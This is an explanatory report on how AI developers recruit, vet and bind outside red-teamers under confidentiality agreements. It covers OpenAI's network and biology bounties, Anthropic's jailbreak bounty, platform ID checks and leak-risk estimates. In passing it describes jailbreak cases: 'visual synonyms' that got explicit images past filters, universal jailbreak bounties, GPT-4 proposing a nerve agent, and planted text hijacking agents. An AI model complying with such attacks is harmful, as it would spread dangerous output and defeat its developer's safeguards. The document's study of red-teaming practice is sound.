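# Freelance AI red-teamers: selection, contracts and confidentiality

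## Who the outside testers are and how developers recruit them

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful, wrong or forbidden behaviour so that its developer can fix the fault. AI companies use their own employees for this, but they also bring in outsiders, including chemists, lawyers, linguists, security researchers and hobbyists who are good at provoking such behaviour in chatbots. These contract red-teamers, or testers, work under an agreement with the developer or its agent, sometimes months before the model is released to the public. They usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal specified information.

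Outside testers work in campaigns. A campaign is a round of testing with a stated model, subject area, period and group of testers, called a cohort. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs one. Staff first ask what they don't know about the model and which kinds of attacker worry them, then pick a cohort to match. They also choose which version of the model to give the testers, since testing an early version without safeguards reveals different things from testing a finished one. The testers receive instructions and an interface, and write up what they find, usually in a fixed format that covers the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm and a rating of the risk. Staff can turn these write-ups into automated tests and rerun them on later models. OpenAI publishes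 some of the findings in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's testing and risks at release.

### Why developers go outside

Developers recruit outside testers mostly because no company's staff covers every subject and language. OpenAI had scientists help assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi and found that it made up names, numbers and events more often in Farsi, according to *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article (Murgia, 2023). A team working only in English would have missed that difference. Microsoft applies the same reasoning in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a July 2026 announcement about testing that needs regional or specialist knowledge.

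This kind of testing also finds faults that nobody had thought to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature showed the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators used "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, to get sexually explicit pictures past the filters. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

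Ahmad and colleagues also argue that outside experts make testing more independent by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because the developer picks the testers, often pays them, and uses the NDA to control much of what they can publish. Testers have no career inside the company to protect, which gives them some independence, but far less than an audit would require. OpenAI has described outside testing as a complement to third-party audits.

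Software now does much of the searching for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden questions. It still used external testers too.

Individuals get this work through a one-off invitation, a standing network, an invite-only bounty, or placement by a staffing or data-labelling firm.

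### One-off invitations

A developer may approach a person about testing one model and make the agreement with them directly. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and later described its early practice as "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments".

The cohort that tested GPT-4 in 2022 is unusually well documented. Murgia reported that it consisted of 50 academics and experts, who each gave between 10 and 40 hours over six months. They included teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, largely from the United States and Europe. The Financial Times named fourteen testers it had interviewed. Ten of these worked or studied at a university or college, among them a computational chemist, a community-college English instructor and two AI researchers from Valencia. The other four were Boru Gollo, a Nairobi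 lawyer and the only African tester in the cohort; a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations; the co-founder of a video-editing startup; and Pakzad, who runs a nonprofit. The fourteen are not a random sample, because they agreed to talk to a newspaper, so the other 36 may have included a smaller share of academics.

### Standing networks

A red-teaming network is a standing list of approved outside experts whom a developer can call on for particular projects. OpenAI announced one in September 2023 and invited specialists in 26 listed fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity and anthropology, to apply. It told applicants that not every member would work on every model, that they might work as little as five hours a year, and that it would pay members when they took part in a project. Testers still deal directly with the developer and work under an NDA. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement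 whether members sign one NDA on joining or a new one for each project.

Applications to the network closed on 1 December 2023. In an earlier notice OpenAI said that it "may re-open for future rounds in the near future", but its page still carries the 2023 closing date and no later call seems to exist. OpenAI still listed the network as part of its testing process in *Early access for safety testing*, a December 2024 call for researchers, and in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published that April. The report also says that GPT-4o had more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published in November, refers only to "structured red teaming efforts" and does not name the network. OpenAI may well still call on people it admitted in 2023,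 but newcomers appear to have no way to apply.

The closest thing to a successor is Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026. One part of it makes unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The other is a network of individual specialists who can take part directly in red teaming where Microsoft's own team lacks the language, regional knowledge or technical background. Microsoft said it was still building this network.

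### Invite-only bounties

An invite-only bug bounty pays admitted participants who report qualifying flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already running one through HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies, when it announced a new track in August 2024. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company offered selected applicants early access to unreleased safeguards and asked them to find universal jailbreaks. An attack counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

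In a second round in May 2025, participants attacked an unreleased version of Anthropic's safety classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. The round was due to end on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants into a new invite-only programme on Claude Opus 4. The current programme has no closing date and takes applications on a rolling basis, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

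OpenAI adopted the format a year after Anthropic and has limited it to biology and chemistry. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would make ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, answer ten dangerous questions. OpenAI invited people from its list of vetted biology red-teamers and also considered new applicants. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the challenge on the company's next model, with testing from 16 September. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April 2026, the company cut the questions to five and began admitting people in successive cohorts, so applicants who missed the first might join a later one. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6.

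Amazon opened a private bounty for its Nova models in November 2025, with a live event in Austin for university teams and professional security researchers. It planned to invite more people in early 2026. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI run anything comparable for individuals. The lack of a public page would be weak evidence that they don't, since a private programme doesn't need one.

Companies let the general public report some faults. But when OpenAI (2026) started a public safety bounty in March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. Testers can also enter contests outside the developers' own programmes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies.

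Bounty contracts are a little more complicated than those in the other direct routes, because a platform may act as an intermediary between the developer and the tester. Applicants to Anthropic's programme need a HackerOne account and receive their invitations there, but Anthropic selects the participants, sets the rules, requires the NDA and takes broad rights to use whatever they submit. OpenAI also requires accepted applicants to sign an NDA before they join its bounty platform. Both programmes pay only for successful attacks, whereas network members are paid for their time.

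These bounties don't really replace OpenAI's network. They are how OpenAI now takes on testers it doesn't already know, and they probably suit a skilled jailbreaker better than the network did. But the network recruited people to explore a model from the standpoint of their own field, whereas a bounty participant attacks one defence on one subject. An anthropologist or a child safety specialist could apply to the network in 2023 but has no obvious way to take part today.

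### Staffing and data-labelling firms

Some testers come through ordinary staffing agencies or data-labelling firms, which pay large numbers of people to write, sort and grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. In either case, the developer has a contract with the firm, and the firm has a separate one with the tester. The firm passes on the developer's secrecy rules in its own paperwork, and a tester with a complaint about pay or access has to take it up with the firm.

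It is hard to say how much red teaming happens this way. Ahmad and colleagues divide external testers into individuals with relevant expertise, academic groups and organisations that specialise in red teaming, with no separate category for agency workers. They mention that some campaigns use a data-labelling interface, which steers testers into narrow tasks and produces tidier data than free exploration. Such work would suit a labelling firm's workforce, though the paper does not make this connection.

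### What a tester holds

However they are recruited, testers end up with things that a developer has reason to protect. Anthropic lists several in its bounty rules, and accounts of past campaigns describe the rest.

- Access to the model. Anthropic's participants reach it through a model alias, a temporary or coded name that stands for the model and safeguards under test. In some campaigns the access goes deeper. For assessments of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, one that will answer any request, harmful or not.
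- Working jailbreaks, and whatever the model produced in response. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even the jailbreaks it has since fixed, presumably because an old attack can suggest a new one. The outputs can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Andrew White, the chemist in the GPT-4 cohort, used the model to propose a new nerve agent and, once he had connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, to find a place to make it.
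- The test questions. In a biology bounty these show which pieces of knowledge the developer considers most dangerous, and a leaked set is also a poor test, since an attacker can prepare for it.
- Details of the safeguards, such as what a classifier screens for and where it fails.
- Knowledge of the model itself and of its timing. The GPT-4 cohort worked on a model that OpenAI did not release until March 2023. The GPT-4o testers had successive versions for several months before launch, and anyone who watches a model's safeguards mature can make a fair guess at the release date.
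- The names of other testers, whom someone in search of a jailbreak might approach.

A developer can cut off the first of these immediately. Offboarding, which ends a tester's access and membership of a programme, does not affect the others, so for those the developer has to rely on the agreement and the tester's good faith.

### What evidence exists

Public information about these arrangements comes from several sources. Application pages and programme rules show what developers ask of testers but not which applicants they reject. Pay figures come from the same pages and from press interviews. Technical papers and system cards describe campaigns from the developer's side, and testers give their own accounts as far as their NDAs allow. Reports of leaks cover only breaches that someone noticed and made public. Statutes and policy proposals address what a tester may disclose despite a contract.

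Complete contracts are rarely public. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside parties that assess models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative and did not say whether individual red-teamers sign the same terms. One clause helps explain why full contracts are scarce, because it treats "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information. A supplier who published the whole agreement without OpenAI's permission would breach it.

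## Application rules and admission records: how testers are chosen

Developers want testers who can find faults in a model and will keep them confidential. Application pages show fairly well how developers look for skill at finding faults, and Anthropic has published figures from one round of admissions. Much less is public about how anyone checks whether applicants will keep what they find confidential.

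### OpenAI's criteria for its network

When OpenAI invited applications to its red-teaming network in 2023, it listed seven criteria. Three concern skill: expertise or experience in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language, and technical ability, which OpenAI marked "not required". Applicants also didn't need experience with AI. Two more, diverse backgrounds and diverse geography, apply to the group as a whole.

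Only "no conflicts of interest" is clearly about trust. The remaining criterion, a passion for improving AI safety, is partly about trust because people who care about the work's purpose have a reason to follow its rules, though anyone can claim to have that passion.

OpenAI's call did not define "conflict of interest" or explain how the company would look for one. It also did not mention identity checks, background checks or references. OpenAI may have carried out some of these checks after people applied, but there seems to be no public record of this.

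OpenAI made a new selection from the members for each project, and told applicants that later campaigns would emphasise new perspectives. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the selection varied with the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to experience with misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. Bringing in new people each time is a sensible way to find new faults, but it is worse for secrecy, because more people learn about unreleased models and the developer knows less about how each of them has behaved in the past.

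### Anthropic's 2024 admissions

The best record of how testers were chosen comes from Anthropic's first bounty for universal jailbreaks. In its August 2024 announcement, *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic asked for experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results.

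The application form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic had its model Claude 3 Opus grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the highest scorers. It also considered how much time applicants had. Six of the 405 came through other routes, which Sharma and colleagues don't describe.

Applicants described their own experience as new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunting. Most of the people Anthropic invited claimed some experience, and they included professors and contractors who had already red-teamed language models. The cohort also included "motivated newcomers", although the announcement had asked for experts.

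About half of the applicants were accepted, so the selection was fairly light. It also seems to have been poor at predicting who would do the work. Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of the 405 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the safety classifiers at least three times. More than half of the people who scored well on effort and the other measures therefore did little or nothing. Delay may explain some of this, because applications closed in mid-August and Anthropic planned to reply in the autumn, by which time people's plans could have changed. Still, if written applications are a weak guide to who will take part, they are probably also a weak guide to who will keep information confidential.

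Sharma and colleagues do not report the wording of the questions or the pass mark. They also do not say whether a person reviewed Claude's grades, or how closely those grades matched the ones a human would have given.

### What a written ethics answer can reveal

An ethics question can screen out people who don't understand the rules or don't accept them. Suppose applicants must explain what they would do after finding a jailbreak that produces weapons advice. Reviewers can easily reject someone who says they would post it online to impress their followers. Writing a thoughtful answer also takes time, which puts off people with only a passing interest.

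Screening applicants by their written answers can do little to stop someone who intends to leak, because that person knows which answer will earn an invitation and can have a chatbot write it. Using a model as the grader adds another weakness, because many applicants claimed to be good at manipulating language models. Sharma and colleagues describe no attempts to trick the grader and no precautions against them.

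A sincere tester may still be careless enough to send a screenshot to a friend, and a question about principles won't detect this. To find out whether the ethics scores had any value, Anthropic would have to compare them with how testers later behaved. It hasn't published such a comparison, and one cohort would probably contain too few known breaches for a conclusive result.

A tester's past conduct is better evidence of how they will handle confidential material. Anthropic (2025) began its May 2025 round with people from the 2024 cohort, whose conduct it had already seen, apart from any breaches that had not come to light. It also invited applications from other experienced red-teamers and people with demonstrated skill at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic publishes no admission criteria for its current programme.

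### Admission to OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI also prefers people it knows, but it has not said how many are on its list of vetted biology red-teamers or what the vetting involved.

Newcomers fill in a short form. For the first of these bounties, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), they gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI used the same form for GPT-5. For the ongoing programme that began in July 2026, it lists only name, affiliation and experience. Applicants also need an existing ChatGPT account.

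The plan tested skill, since someone who didn't know how to attack a model would struggle to write a convincing one. The affiliation is the closest thing to an institutional reference in these programmes. It lets OpenAI look up an applicant at a university or company, though OpenAI doesn't publicly ask for a letter from the employer. Independent jailbreakers may have no affiliation to give.

The timetable suggests that checks on some newcomers were quick. In the first round, OpenAI accepted applications until 29 July 2025 and began testing the same day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applications for the next round closed on 15 September, one day before testing began. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis, so early applicants may have had longer checks, and late applicants may have started after testing opened. But these dates fit a brief review of credentials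 better than a full background check, which usually takes five to seven working days at Mercor, a firm that recruits specialists for AI developers.

### Identity and background checks

HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounty, now requires people to verify their identity before they submit a report to any programme that pays rewards. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, applicants normally have to be at least 18, and they photograph a passport or similar document for an outside firm, Veriff, to check. Each person can verify only one profile and must renew it every year. The companies that run bounties can't see anyone's verification status or waive the requirement.

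HackerOne's ID verification rule very likely covers anyone who joins Anthropic's programme today, because Anthropic requires participants to open their Claude account with a HackerOne email alias, which they can claim only after verification. The rule probably didn't cover everyone in the 2024 cohort. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* describes it as new and distinguishes it from HackerOne's older checks before paying someone. A participant who never earned a bounty in 2024 may never have shown any identification.

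Bugcrowd, a rival platform, similarly requires an identity document and a photograph of the researcher's face for the bounties it manages, including private ones (*Verifying Your Identity*). OpenAI's announcements don't name the platform that hosts its biology bounty, so it is unclear whether a rule like this applies there.

HackerOne introduced these checks to reduce low-quality reports, and Bugcrowd complained of people who used several accounts to get round bans and flood it with poor submissions. Neither platform was trying to protect secrets, and a passport check doesn't show whether a tester is discreet, but the checks still help with confidentiality. A developer can hardly enforce an NDA against someone whose real name it doesn't know, and a person who has lost access for leaking will find it harder to return under another name.

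HackerOne offers a stricter tier called Clear, which includes a criminal background check. HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement* also allow it to check court records, sanctions lists and professional references, and to repeat the checks later. HackerOne runs the fullest criminal check that local law permits, so the depth varies by country. HackerOne says companies can decide whether their programme needs this screening, and Anthropic has not said that its programme does. Clear members now need at least $15,000 in lifetime bounty earnings, which would rule out most newcomers of the kind Anthropic admitted in 2024, as well as an expert virologist who had never hunted for software bugs.

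Checks on past behaviour may be more useful than criminal record checks, since someone with a clean record can still have a habit of posting things they shouldn't. Bugcrowd's *Trust Engineering Data Sheet* (2023) described how the company reviewed people's conduct in earlier programmes and on social media before giving them access to private programmes. It is unclear how thorough these reviews were, or whether Bugcrowd still does them in the same way.

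Sanctions rules are easier to find for ordinary security work than for red teaming. In a policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic bars people on sanctions lists, and residents of countries under US sanctions, from its public security bounty, which covers flaws in the company's code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's public rules for the model safety bounty have no equivalent clause, though US law would still restrict payments to people on the lists.

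Staffing firms publish the most detailed checks. In their advertisements, they recruit mainly on skill. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, a freelance post open to people in the United States and much of Europe, requires a degree and at least five years of relevant professional experience. Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* asks for a master's degree, a doctorate or equivalent experience, but this is a full-time job with a separate staffing company that places its employees at an AI lab.

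Mercor checks freelancers after making them an offer. According to its *Project onboarding*, the person first signs an offer letter, which unlocks the other steps, including a confidentiality agreement where the project needs one. They must then clear a background check before starting work. They also submit an identity document and a short video of their face, and Mercor's *ID Verification* says they will usually have to do this again for each new offer.

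The background check can cover criminal records, civil lawsuits and international watchlists, and Mercor requires seven years of address history. For finance and legal roles, it also covers sanctions lists and professional disciplinary records. A cleared check stays valid for five years. Mercor gives inconsistent accounts of whether it also checks education and employment, so it is unclear whether anyone confirms that a red-teamer has the degree they claim. The data-labelling firm iMerit warns people in its *Background Check* that they will lose access to its work platforms if they decline the check.

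A freelancer at a staffing firm goes through more documented checks than the biology experts to whom OpenAI gave a helpful-only model. OpenAI may still have vetted those experts. Staffing firms have to give written instructions to large numbers of applicants, whereas a developer can make private enquiries about a few well-known scientists. A developer also has a good reason to keep its methods private, because publishing them would help a dishonest applicant prepare. But this leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the developer vetted its testers carefully or didn't vet them at all.

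### Conflicts of interest

Ahmad and colleagues identify a problem they call "picking early winners". Testers often have their own research or businesses, and early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage over those who have to wait for its release. They call for a solution to this problem but don't propose one.

The GPT-4 testers included a startup founder and AI researchers, who could have used what they learned without disclosing it. A founder who knows months in advance what a model can do has time to plan a product around it, and a researcher can have an experiment ready for release day. An agreement that only forbade disclosure wouldn't prevent this, and such use would be hard to prove. There is no evidence that any of the GPT-4 testers did so.

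Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about a subject usually have a stake in it. OpenAI assured members of its network that they could still publish their research and pursue other opportunities. If it had applied "no conflicts of interest" strictly, it would have had to reject most AI researchers and anyone whose business might use the model, so it presumably meant something narrower, such as working for a competitor.

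Outside testers may reduce the developer's own conflicts of interest, but they bring new ones. A developer could ask testers to declare their interests, and could keep them off projects close to their own business. It could also give them access later or tell them less about the model. All of these measures make the testing somewhat worse, since an expert with no stake is hard to find and late testing leaves less time to fix problems. No developer seems to have published rules of this kind for individual testers.

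### How cohort size affects the risk of a leak

Even the best screening leaves some risk that a tester will leak something, and the overall risk grows with the number of testers. If each tester independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking something during a campaign, the chance of at least one leak among *n* testers is 1 − 0.995^*n*. This is about 14% for 30 testers and 87% for 405, the number that Anthropic invited in 2024.

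The 0.5% rate is illustrative, because nobody has published a real one. The table shows how the result changes with other values. It includes a column for 183 testers, the number who became active in Anthropic's cohort.

| Chance that each tester leaks | 10 testers | 30 testers | 183 testers | 405 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.25% | 2% | 7% | 37% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 60% | 87% |
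| 1% | 10% | 26% | 84% | 98% |

When the individual risk is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the individual risk multiplied by the number of testers. Halving the cohort therefore helps about as much as halving the risk per person. For a cohort of 405 to have the same 14% overall risk as a cohort of 30, a developer would need to reduce the individual risk from 0.5% to about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. I doubt any application form could do this.

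A smaller cohort also means fewer people looking for faults. Withholding secrets from people who won't do any testing reduces the risk of a leak with the least loss of testing. In the example, sharing confidential details only with the 183 active testers would lower the chance of a leak from 87% to 60%. Anthropic couldn't have known in advance who they would be, but a developer can release material in stages as people start work.

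The calculation also treats all leaks as equal, from a passing remark about a release date to a working jailbreak. Anthropic limited the possible damage in 2024 by choosing test questions that were not themselves information hazards. The calculation covers only one campaign. If each of 30 testers has the same 0.5% chance of leaking in each of five campaigns, the chance of at least one leak rises from 14% to 53%.

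Testers are not fully independent. Friends may apply together, or a pay dispute may anger a whole cohort. If the average tester's risk of leaking stays the same, these connections make it more likely that a campaign passes without any leak, but also more likely that several people leak at once.

The risk will also vary from person to person, which matters a lot for screening. Suppose 400 of the 405 testers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, while the other five each have a 32.5% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 91%. Removing those five would cut that chance to 33%, with almost no loss of testing capacity. The developer would have to identify them first, and their behaviour in earlier programmes is probably a better guide than anything on their application forms.

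## Published terms: what the confidentiality agreements forbid and allow

Testers in OpenAI's network, in its biology bounties and in Anthropic's model safety bounty all work under an NDA. The programme pages summarise these agreements in a sentence or a short list instead of reproducing them, and the summaries differ in ways that matter to anyone who later wants to talk about the work.

### OpenAI's network

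When OpenAI recruited for its network in 2023, it warned applicants that projects are often subject to NDAs or "remain confidential for an indefinite period". The Q&A on the same page describes the network's work as being under an NDA, with no exceptions, although "often" suggests that some projects might not need one.

An indefinite period has no fixed end, but it may not be permanent, since OpenAI could later release members from the duty. The announcement doesn't specify an event, such as the model's launch, after which members could speak freely. It also doesn't list what is secret.

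OpenAI has said that joining the network doesn't stop members from publishing their own research, but the NDA still applies to the projects they do for OpenAI. A linguist in the network can presumably publish a study of how public chatbots handle Farsi, but not the results of tests she ran for OpenAI on an unreleased model.

Some cases in between are harder. Suppose the linguist notices during a campaign that a model makes more mistakes when a question mixes two languages. After the launch, she repeats the test from her own account. The data are new, but the idea came from confidential work. Many NDAs restrict using confidential information as well as disclosing it, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's does.

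OpenAI planned to let members discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with each other outside its campaigns. It also noted that it had published many of its red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, so some of a member's work may become public in a form that OpenAI chooses.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

The bounty terms are shorter and stricter. For the first round in July 2025, OpenAI said the NDA covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. It used the same words for the GPT-5 round a month later and the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026.

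OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts (what the tester types) and completions (what the model produces in reply), including those from failed attacks. It also covers "findings" and "communications". "Findings", the broadest of the four terms, certainly includes the conclusion that a safeguard failed, and may include a general lesson about how to attack models of this kind. "Communications" would cover a tester's messages to and from OpenAI, including an argument about whether a partial success deserved a reward. A tester who thought OpenAI had judged a submission unfairly would find it hard to make the case in public without breaching the agreement.

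In the first round, testers' collaborators also had to sign an NDA. Applicants whom OpenAI rejected presumably did not sign one, since the page states the requirement only for accepted applicants and their collaborators.

OpenAI doesn't list anything that participants may say. They can repeat what OpenAI has announced, such as the number of questions and the size of the reward. It is less clear whether they may say that they took part. The agreement covers prompts, completions, findings and communications. Taking part is not itself any of these, but the message accepting someone into the programme is a communication.

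In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. The announcement still required an NDA but no longer said what it covers. I would guess that the agreement is no looser and the announcement is just shorter. People who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round did not have to reapply, and OpenAI didn't say whether those already taking part would have to sign again. The programme also no longer has a closing date, so testers can't argue that secrecy should lapse when a round ends, although OpenAI never promised that it would.

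### Anthropic's model safety bounty

Anthropic publishes the most detailed summary. Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them. Without express permission, they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, "even resolved ones", outside the programme
- the set of test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models under test
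- the identity of other participants
- anything else related to the programme, apart from the two permitted facts.

The last item makes secrecy the default. The list of prohibitions doesn't specifically mention how long Anthropic took to answer a participant's report or how much it paid for one, but the last item covers both.

The phrase "even resolved ones" was probably not written for jailbreaks. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* for ordinary software flaws that asks researchers not to discuss "any vulnerabilities (even resolved items)" outside the programme without its express consent. FINRA also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's guidelines, so FINRA and Anthropic may have started from the same stock wording. Anthropic's terms are less strict in one respect, since FINRA asks people not to discuss the programme at all.

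Read literally, the ban on disclosing "any" jailbreak covers even those that are already public. One of the programme's aims is to provide a single legitimate channel for reporting such jailbreaks, so a participant who reported one circulating on social media would then need permission to talk about it. NDAs normally exempt public information, and Anthropic's full agreement probably does too, but the summary has no such exemption.

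### The terms side by side

| | OpenAI's network | OpenAI's biology bounties | Anthropic's model safety bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Project work, with no public list | Prompts, completions, findings and communications | Jailbreaks, test questions, safeguards, model information, other participants' identities and anything else not expressly permitted |
| For how long | Possibly indefinitely | No period given | No period given; a fix doesn't end the duty |
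| What testers may say | Their own research remains publishable | No list of permitted statements | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| Who can permit more | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, by express consent |
| Penalty for a breach | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in the summary; HackerOne can ban the tester |

None of the three programmes publishes a procedure for getting permission. Anthropic requires its express consent for jailbreaks, but it doesn't say whom to ask, how soon it will answer or on what grounds it would agree. Because consent must be express, a tester whose request goes unanswered doesn't have permission. OpenAI could presumably waive its NDAs, since a party to a contract can usually release the other from a duty owed to it, but its pages don't invite such requests.

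### The HackerOne contract

A complete NDA for individual red-teamers is hard to find, if any is public. The closest document publicly available in full is the contract that everyone on HackerOne accepts, including participants in Anthropic's bounty. It contains several clauses missing from the developers' summaries.

HackerOne's general terms (2024) forbid people to pass confidential information to any third party or to use it for purposes outside the terms. They define confidential information as confidential or proprietary business or technical information about a party that relates to HackerOne's services or to a programme, and they expressly include the content of testers' reports.

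Four kinds of information are exempt: what was already public, what later becomes public, what the recipient already had, and what the recipient gets from a third party who was free to share it. The third exemption is hard to apply to a jailbreak. The tester had it first because she invented it, which might seem to free her to publish it, but the definition names her report as confidential. A company could address this argument by naming jailbreaks in its own NDA, as Anthropic's summary does.

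The contract sets no end date for confidentiality. Duties that by their nature should outlast membership continue after the account closes, and confidentiality is probably one of them. Delaware law governs the contract, and disputes must go to courts there.

HackerOne's terms for testers don't replace the developer's NDA. In the version that took effect on 11 May 2026, HackerOne (2026) states that any contract between a tester and the company running a programme is between those two alone. The company's programme policy also prevails over HackerOne's disclosure guidelines if they conflict. A tester in a dispute with the company must cooperate with HackerOne's mediators before trying other remedies. A tester who has been refused permission to publish can therefore at least complain to the mediators, but nothing in the terms lets them grant permission on the company's behalf.

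HackerOne's code of conduct also forbids people to disclose details of private programmes. HackerOne can ban violators temporarily or permanently from particular programmes or the whole platform, depending on the violation and its view of the person's intentions. A warning counts against someone for 12 months. A permanent ban could hurt a person who lives on bounties more than losing a place in Anthropic's programme.

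The platform's rules also cover conversations between testers. According to HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, someone invited to a private programme must not share its scope or vulnerabilities with anyone outside it, and should ask before telling a possible collaborator that the programme exists. Anthropic does let participants name its programme, but they still can't show a partly working jailbreak to a friend.

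The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* is a public agreement between the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and companies that supply AI applications for evaluation. It allows NIST to publish the results and anonymised, non-proprietary data. An individual tester has much less bargaining power than a government agency, but the agreement shows that a contract for testing AI can protect a company's proprietary information and still let the tester publish.

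### How software security handles disclosure

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually expect to report them privately, give the company time to fix them, and then publish them so that others can learn from them. This custom is called coordinated disclosure, and the main disagreements are about timing.

Anthropic follows this custom for flaws in its own code and infrastructure. In the rules for its public security bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) makes the same commitment. Researchers must wait for the company's written confirmation before they reveal a flaw or even mention that it exists. Neither document sets a deadline for that confirmation, so Anthropic could delay publication for a long time, though this would go against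 its stated policy. In May 2026 the company closed an older disclosure programme and directed new reports to the public bounty.

In a 2024 version of its public security bounty, OpenAI told researchers to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report. The 90-day target is not a guarantee, but with it researchers know when to start asking questions and which team to ask.

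Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these programmes. Someone who finds a coding error that exposes Claude users' data can expect to write about it eventually, but should expect to need Anthropic's permission to write about a jailbreak found through the model safety bounty.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently sets a 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws that the company finds in other people's software. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will aim to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch comes out if that is earlier. It generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The deadlines can move, for example when a maintainer is close to a fix. Flaws in Anthropic's own models have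 no disclosure deadline.

There are reasons to treat the two differently. Users often have to install a software patch themselves, and publishing the flaw gives them a reason to hurry. A developer can fix a jailbreak on its own servers without users doing anything. Jailbreak fixes are also harder to confirm. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI said that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". On that view, a fixed jailbreak may be one version of an attack that still works in other forms, and publishing it could help people find them.

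In 2026, Anthropic released a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score on this measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating without any change to the attack. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for such jailbreaks at the same time, but its announcement doesn't include disclosure terms.

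OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty does accept some other AI-specific faults, such as planted text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak a user's data.

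#### Warning other developers

A universal jailbreak found on one company's model may work on another's. Anthropic tells people who find software flaws that they are free to report similar ones to other organisations, and that it will never try to restrict this. The summary for the model safety bounty has no such promise and bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent.

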